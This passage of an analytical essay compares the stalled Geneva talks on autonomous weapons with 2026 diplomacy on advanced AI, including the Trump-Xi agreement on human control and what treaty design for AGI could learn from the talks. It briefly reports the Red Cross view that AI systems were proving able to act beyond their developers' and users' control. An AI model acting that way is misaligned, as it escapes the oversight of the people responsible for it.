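The claim about goodwill has less support. If the talks had been using up a fixed supply of it, support for new rules should have shrunk. In 2024, 166 states voted for a UN resolution on the weapons, and 163 did so in October 2026. The two resolutions had different texts, so the small difference means little, but support has clearly not collapsed. Governments also started new talks on AI in 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist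 regulation" of superintelligence, but he objects to outside control of the technology in general, and nothing links his view to the Geneva talks. Government votes do not measure goodwill among AI companies, however, which is what one critic later said he had meant.

The prediction about credibility is the hardest to test, because no rules have passed and legislators cannot yet judge the campaigners by the results. The forum's own credibility has suffered more visibly. Pakistan had told the conference that its decision would determine whether the convention remained credible, and Løvold concluded that states serious about AI weapons would have to go elsewhere.

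### Talks on advanced AI in the same year

Diplomacy on advanced AI moved much faster. In September 2026 Amodei urged companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development, and he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Days later, according to the Associated Press, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which companies would police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors.

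These agreements were quick partly because they involved few parties and required little of them. No court can enforce the accord, and a dialogue commits both sides only to talk. Geneva has not done badly by that standard, since its eleven principles of 2019 were also non-binding and took only a few years. It has been slow because states there are trying to turn agreement into law, which the AI talks had not yet attempted.

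On 19 November, during the week of the Geneva conference, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi proposed working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to China's state news agency. VOA notes that no written statement after their talks included the agreement on military decisions.

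Bessent's wording differs from the Geneva text. A drone that chooses one soldier to kill meets that text's characterization of an autonomous weapon, but few generals would call its attack a major military action. If the two presidents meant what he reported, their agreement might rule out a machine that starts an offensive but still permit most of the weapons campaigners want to ban.

The clearest link between the two sets of talks is that American delegates cited the Shenzhen summit in Geneva. According to RBC-Ukraine, they told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but they still declined to support a binding treaty. The United States had already opposed binding rules at the 2021 conference and again in September 2026. At most, the summit let it add the argument that it was dealing with the matter elsewhere, which is limited support for the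 view that AI diplomacy crowded out the weapons talks.

Concern about losing control of AI also helped the case for regulating autonomous weapons. In its statement on the Geneva result, quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the Red Cross argued that AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that states therefore had to act on autonomous weapons without delay. Three days later, the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued at a Security Council debate on rapid technological change that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

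The wider diplomatic calendar gives little support to the idea that autonomous weapons crowd out existential risk. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of a Swedish peace research institute, found that in 2025 AI was on the agenda of many international forums, while discussions of autonomous weapons also spread from Geneva to New York. Diplomats' time is still limited, especially for small countries. In September Panama proposed that the expert group meet for no more than five days if its new mandate merely repeated the old one, because Geneva's disarmament calendar was so full. That is real competition for time, but it came from other disarmament meetings rather than from talks on superintelligence.

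### What a failed rehearsal could teach

Aguirre could reply that even a failed rehearsal is useful if it shows governments what to do differently with AGI. The most obvious lesson is to avoid forums where every member has a veto. To avoid a veto, states banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW, and Reaching Critical Will points out that supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went to the General Assembly for the same reason. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the failure of the 2021 conference as the best opportunity in years for effective action. Five years later, states were still negotiating in the CCW, although Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as an alternative.

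Without a veto, a reluctant power can no longer block the text, but it can still refuse to sign. Since 2023 the Netherlands has promoted a separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI, and the United States and China both declined to sign the 2026 declaration, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma".

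A weapons treaty can do some good even without the major powers. Every member that destroys its landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever the United States does. A treaty on superintelligence would do much less good without the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models and one dangerous system could harm everyone. For AGI, it may therefore be better to start with the few countries whose consent is essential and invite the rest later. The Shenzhen meeting is an early example of this approach and its weakness. The two leaders could agree in an afternoon, but they put nothing in writing, so other countries cannot hold them to it.

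In their work on definitions, the experts judge a weapon by what it can do, whatever its makers intended. The same test could suit AGI, since a model designed to write software may also be able to break into computers. Governments would first need to agree on what their terms mean. According to Rediff, Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so a ban on superintelligence in their sense would cover an ordinary chatbot.

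Governments have learned very little about verification from the talks. The chair's summary of the agreed elements mentions no inspections. Russia wants each state to decide how it controls its weapons, and the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. Neither would let a country find out whether its rival was cheating. To prepare governments for AGI, talks like these would have to include some checking, for instance by letting rivals examine the test records of an older weapon that neither side considers secret.

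Some of these lessons did not require another twelve years of talks, because the CCW's earlier attempt to ban anti-personnel mines had already shown how a consensus forum treats a weapon that armies value. Its members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, and the countries that wanted one left to negotiate it among themselves. They finished in little more than a year.
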